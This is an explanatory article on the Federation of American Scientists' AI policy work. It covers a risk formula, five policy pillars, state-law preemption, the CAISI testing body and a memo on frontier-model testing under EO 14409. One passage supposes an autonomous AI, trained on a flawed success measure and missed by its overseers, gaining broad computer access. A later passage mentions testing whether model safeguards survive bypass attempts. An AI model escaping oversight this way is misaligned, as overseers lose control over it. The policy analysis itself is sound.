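Threat covers who might cause harm, what they intend and what they can do. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the damage that follows. In one of FAS's examples, polio vaccination made people less vulnerable and slowed the spread of the disease, so the risk fell sharply even though the virus survived.

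Because the factors are multiplied, modest changes compound quickly. If, for illustration, each factor starts at 1 and AI raises all three by 20 per cent, risk becomes 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728, an increase of about 73 per cent. Under the formula, defenders could return risk to roughly 1 without stopping the threat by cutting vulnerability to about 0.69 (1.2 × 0.69 × 1.2 ≈ 1).

These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very hard to find because there is no unit for a terrorist group's intentions or a hospital network's weakness. The factors also affect one another. If a bank improves its security and cuts its vulnerability by 20 per cent, criminals may respond with 25 per cent more effort, which would return the risk to its original level (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). FAS acknowledges that attackers adapt and calls the formula a heuristic, not a literal equation.

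Accidents are harder for the formula to handle because FAS defines threat as intent multiplied by capability. False alarms in warning systems are among the nuclear dangers that concern FAS most, but they involve no hostile intent, so the formula gives them a threat of zero, and therefore a risk of zero, however many people might die.

The formula is least reliable if AI systems begin to act on their own. Normally a threat comes from outside and exploits a weakness. The Federation of American Scientists points out that with autonomous AI, the weakness could create the threat. This could happen if a developer trains a system on a flawed measure of success, its overseers miss the result, and someone gives it broad access to other computers. If threat rises in proportion to vulnerability, a 20 per cent increase in vulnerability raises risk by 44 per cent (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), even if the consequences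 stay the same. The formula is still useful as a checklist of places to intervene, but governments cannot use it to calculate how much a policy would reduce risk.

### A foundation and five pillars

FAS's recommendations start with the government's own abilities, which it calls the foundation for its five pillars. It wants more resources for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, and a reserve of outside experts agencies could call on in a crisis. Agencies would also need trusted channels to AI companies and foreign governments, and clear rules for their own use of AI.

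| Pillar | Main proposals | Factors it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and early warning | Test reliability in realistic conditions; track how far AI automates AI research | Uncertainty about all three |
| Control of the technology | Protect models from theft; restrict dangerous capabilities; require safety plans | Threat and vulnerability |
| Rules for deployment | Independent review of high-risk uses; incident reporting; meaningful human control | Vulnerability and consequence |
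| Advantage for defenders | Fund defensive tools; give trusted defenders early access to new models | Threat and vulnerability |
| Resilience | Prepare hospitals, utilities and public health systems for failures; plan for loss of control | Consequence |

Reddie, Stephenson and Lim also wrote a short version for policymakers, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*. Its recommendations are much the same in substance as the full report's, but it lists six because it separates early warning from testing. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) presented the full report on 20 May at a gala in Washington, where it also gave awards for work on AI.

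The pillars fit the evidence well, because FAS could not establish how fast AI will improve or how much it helps attackers, and it favoured measures that are worthwhile in most cases. Hospitals need better cybersecurity even if AI progress slows, and DNA screening would help against an attacker who never used AI. Early access for defenders is riskier, because it delays useful tools for everyone else and someone has to decide who counts as a defender.

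FAS left several of the hardest choices open. It did not estimate what the pillars would cost, and it discussed restrictions on advanced AI chips in only one sentence. It also listed what meaningful human control requires in each field as an unanswered question. Fifteen months earlier, the nuclear workshop had urged experts to define that term for Congress.

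## What has FAS argued about federal AI law and AI safety institutes?

FAS supports government testing of advanced AI and public research on how to make it reliable. It accepts that a national framework may one day replace state AI laws, but it opposed a plan to block those laws before Congress had passed a replacement. FAS has said much more about the agencies and research programmes it wants than about what the law should require of AI companies.

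### Advice on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) responded with *Securing American AI Leadership*, a set of 22 recommendations, many of them condensed from earlier memos. FAS tailored its response to the administration, crediting the first Trump administration with laying the groundwork for American leadership in AI and arguing for safety largely on the ground that people will not adopt technology they distrust.

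FAS also proposed a national initiative on explainability, the study of why AI systems produce the outputs they do. Agencies, companies and universities would share models, data and tests, and FAS compared the initiative to the Human Genome Project. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had run an explainability programme from 2017 to 2021, but FAS argued that AI had changed enough since then to justify a larger one.

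On safety, FAS suggested that developers report dangerous new capabilities to the government in confidence, and that a voluntary hub collect reports of AI incidents. It also wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith, and a programme to evaluate what AI can do in biology. FAS called these ideas "limited, targeted government action". None of them would let the government stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. That probably made them easier for this administration to accept, but it also left officials dependent on what companies chose to tell them.

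The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The Federation of American Scientists praised the plan's support for research on AI interpretability, control and robustness, its proposals on AI evaluation and biosecurity, and the role it gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in dealing with national security risks.

Its main criticisms concerned state laws, covered below, and the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidelines from the standards agency NIST. The administration wanted NIST to delete the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion and to climate change. FAS replied that bias in AI systems is measurable and affects people's access to health care, housing and jobs. It gave bias against rural communities as one example, perhaps because Republicans might care about it. On climate, FAS argued that the country could not build AI infrastructure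 well while ignoring the energy and other resources it uses.

FAS also objected to a rule that federal agencies should buy AI only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". That phrase has no standard definition. A developer's choice of training data, fine-tuning and standing instructions can all change a model's answers in ways that nobody fully understands. FAS feared that agencies would misuse such a vague test, and it recommended more transparency about how developers build their systems.

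FAS's most practical objection was that the plan would remain "aspirational" without funding, staff and deadlines. It pointed out that the administration was cutting budgets and personnel across the government at the same time, and called on Congress to make up the shortfall.

### State AI laws and preemption

Preemption means that a federal law overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. On 25 June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists (2025) urged Congress to reject a provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget measure. The provision, which the Senate was about to vote on, would have required states to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive certain federal broadband grants.

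FAS wrote that blocking all state regulation without federal action would leave "a dangerous vacuum". Because AI was changing quickly, FAS wanted several levels of government to be able to respond. It described states as "laboratories of democracy" that can try out policies and adapt them to local needs. It also thought it was wrong to make states choose between broadband and AI rules.

The Senate voted the moratorium down by 99 to 1, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025). FAS also opposed the moratorium, but senators of almost every political view voted against it, so the result is poor evidence of any single group's influence.

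A few weeks later, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) revived a milder version of the idea. It recommended keeping federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, while promising not to interfere with "prudent laws". FAS objected that the plan let officials withhold money if a state's rules might "hinder the effectiveness" of the funding, a standard loose enough for an administration to use against almost any state law it disliked.

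Supporters of preemption worry about the burden on companies that operate in many states. The American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* counted around 700 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2024 and argued that a patchwork of laws would cause legal confusion and raise compliance costs, including for small businesses that merely use AI.

The number of bills exaggerates the problem, because most bills never become law. But a small company that sells software in thirty states faces extra costs if those states' rules conflict. FAS agreed that it is sensible to avoid "unnecessary red tape" and argued that, without national standards, state rules are a way to find out what works. That is a good reason to let states go first, but the company still bears the costs in the meantime, and the only remedy FAS offered was a possible federal framework.

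Since then the debate has moved to proposals that FAS's 2025 statement does not settle. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*, set up a process for identifying state AI policies that the administration may challenge. Congress then began to consider drafts that combined preemption with federal rules:

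- In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". One safety group told reporters that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
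- In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

In 2025, FAS objected to preempting state AI laws without federal rules to replace them. These drafts would create federal rules, so FAS would have to judge whether they were strong enough and covered the same subjects as the state laws. For instance, a federal law on catastrophic risk would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool. The House draft might leave states free to protect that applicant, since it focuses more on state laws about developing models than on laws about using them. A broader override might prevent states from doing so.

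FAS took no position on either draft in the press releases it issued between 30 March and 10 November 2026. When it introduced its new AI safety fellows that autumn, it mentioned that bipartisan legislation had raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, but did not support or oppose the idea. It said that no single proposal could deal with every risk, and called for better evaluation, updated laws and more capable government.

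### Bills FAS has endorsed, and senators it has honoured

In September 2024 the House science committee approved three AI bills that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had formally endorsed, including the Small Business AI Act and the Expanding AI Voices Act. One of the three would let the National Science Foundation award AI scholarships in fields such as agriculture and manufacturing, and fund training for schoolteachers. All three had bipartisan support, and none would have regulated AI developers.

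FAS continued to endorse legislation in 2026, backing a bill to coordinate federal planning for extreme weather and other natural hazards. Its press releases from late March to early November that year included no endorsement of an AI bill.

It did give awards to two senators for their leadership on AI policy. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, received them at the *Converging Risks* gala in May 2026. In its announcement, the Federation of American Scientists cited these measures on AI:

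| Senator | Measure | Purpose, as FAS described it |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn | National framework for AI, proposed in December 2025 | Require companies to assess risks; set rules on training data and deepfakes |
| Blackburn | TRAIN Act | Help copyright holders find out whether developers trained generative AI on their work |
| Blumenthal | AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Hold AI companies accountable for training on copyrighted material |
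| Blumenthal | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Create an AI risk evaluation programme in the Department of Energy |
| Blumenthal | GUARD Act | Protect children from harm by AI chatbots |

FAS gave Senator Blackburn an award but did not present it as an endorsement of her bills. Her work overlaps most clearly with FAS's own position on the 2025 moratorium, which she helped defeat. FAS praised her for having "successfully fought" a provision that would have stopped states from protecting their citizens for a decade. The praise came almost a year after FAS's own statement, so FAS evidently still thought the moratorium was a bad idea.

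FAS also praised several lawmakers it had invited to the gala, including Senator Elissa Slotkin, whose AI Guardrails Act would forbid using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This is close to FAS's own advice to keep AI away from launch authority. The other award winners included Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and Sneha Revanur, whose group Encode campaigns on federal AI policy. The people FAS honoured may well disagree about how strict AI law should be.

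That June, Isler testified to a House subcommittee about technology in general. She listed standards among the factors that determine which country leads, and asked Congress to coordinate standards with research, procurement and supply chains.

### The AI Safety Institute and CAISI

FAS has been most consistent about the government's AI testing body. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST without legislation, so a later administration could close it or change its purpose. FAS belonged to the institute's consortium of outside organisations. In July 2024, FAS and 49 other groups asked the Senate commerce committee to authorise the institute in law (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). The signatories included the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards.

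Two days later the committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have done so. Blackburn was one of the bill's sponsors. Congress did not pass it before the session ended, and the institute entered 2025 without a firm legal basis.

FAS also helped lead a letter asking Senate appropriators to fund NIST's work on AI. In the FAS announcement, Correa said that to "pinch pennies now would be a shortsighted mistake". In its comments on the Action Plan, FAS proposed a non-profit NIST Foundation that could combine public and private money and help the agency hire specialists. The Department of Energy already has a similar foundation. However, NIST would need strict rules about donors, because some of the companies most able to give make the models it tests.

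In the same comments, FAS asked the Trump administration to make the Safety Institute "a key pillar of American AI excellence". It emphasised that the institute tests model security and has industry support. The administration kept the institute but renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and FAS continued to support it.

FAS has also published proposals for a stronger government testing body. One of the 2025 AI safety fellowship memos called for a National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security. According to the summary by Stephenson and colleagues, the center would provide continuing, independent technical assessments and coordinate emergency responses. In July 2025, FAS pointed to its published ideas on how CAISI could do more for AI reliability and security, probably meaning this memo. The memo represents its author's view. *Converging Risks* also asked for more resources for CAISI.

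### A proposal for testing frontier models

CAISI now shares the work of testing AI models with the intelligence services. EO 14409, issued in 2026, directs several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. A model that passes a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls this approach largely voluntary and describes a continuing shift from AI safety, in the sense of giving AI human values, towards protecting AI and other systems from attack.

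An expert at IAPS called the order's classified benchmarks and closer work with industry important steps towards managing security risks, but critics object to the secrecy. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* questions whether an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), should judge the most powerful AI systems. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise in which the tests stay classified but the government publishes a rough measure of computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review. In early November 2026 the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

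FAS published a memo on the order, *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI*, which presents its author's proposal and not an FAS position. The author's main concern is that the NSA director helps write the tests and then decides which models meet the threshold. With no outside check, the NSA could mislabel a harmless model as dangerous and delay its release, or miss a dangerous one. Developers might also refuse to take part, since they cannot see the tests or find out whether the NSA applies them equally to competitors.

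The memo would give the testing to federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), non-profit or university-run bodies that do research for a government sponsor. The author names four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks, as they do now.
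2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Department of Defense assigns it to a suitable research centre.
3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers. It might check whether the model can find and exploit software flaws, and whether its safeguards survive repeated attempts to get round them.
4. The centre sends its sponsor a classified report on whether the model exceeds each threshold, falls short or remains undetermined.
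5. The NSA director reads the results and makes the final decision.

The model for this is FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Independent assessors examine a company's security, and government officials decide whether to accept the risk.

The author estimates a cost of $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The centres would start with 15 to 30 evaluations a year, so the running cost would be $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. The work would need the equivalent of 38 to 58 full-time technical staff, less than 1 per cent of the 6,053 that Congress lets the Department of Defense use at its research centres each year. The author calls the staffing estimate hypothetical because the department does not publish how it divides those staff among the centres. If the money is not available, the department could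 begin with a one-year pilot.

The paper gives two reasons for not relying on CAISI, which seems the obvious alternative because it already works with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing before release. First, CAISI's budget and staff are probably too small to complete enough evaluations within 30 days. Second, the order keeps authority with national security agencies, and CAISI is not one. The second reason is stronger, because more funding could address the first. The tens of millions of dollars a year for research centres could instead go to CAISI, and FAS has been asking Congress to give it such money since the institute's early days.

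The memo also responds to criticism of the research centres. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, has raised concerns about weak oversight, contracts awarded without competition and centres taking on work beyond their mission. The memo says these are problems of cost and management that do little to reduce the centres' technical ability. It adds that AI companies cannot influence the centres through funding, because government sponsors provide the money.

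That makes the centres independent of AI companies, but not of the government. The Department of Defense would pay for the tests, and the NSA, which is part of the department, sponsors one of the four centres, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The author concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still improve on the current arrangement. They would be an improvement, because the NSA director would have to make decisions against a written record produced by someone else. But developers would still be unable to see the tests or compare their treatment with that of competitors, so the memo is less persuasive about why they should take part.

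Its second proposal addresses that problem more directly. The order does not define who can be a trusted partner, although early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable. The author warns that the government could favour companies it already knows. In 2021 the cybersecurity agency CISA set up an industry partnership without publishing clear membership rules. Its first members were mostly large companies such as Microsoft and Google Cloud, and CISA's advisers later told it to explain how others could join.

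NIST would therefore publish criteria after a public comment period. A partner would need a specific role in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to keep the model safe, and a record of how it used the model. The public benefit would have to match the commercial advantage, and a partner could not be selected because of a business relationship with the developer. Writing the criteria would cost about $2.5 million, and updating them would cost less than $1 million a year. This half of the memo is easier to adopt because it is cheap and would not require the NSA to give up any control over the tests.
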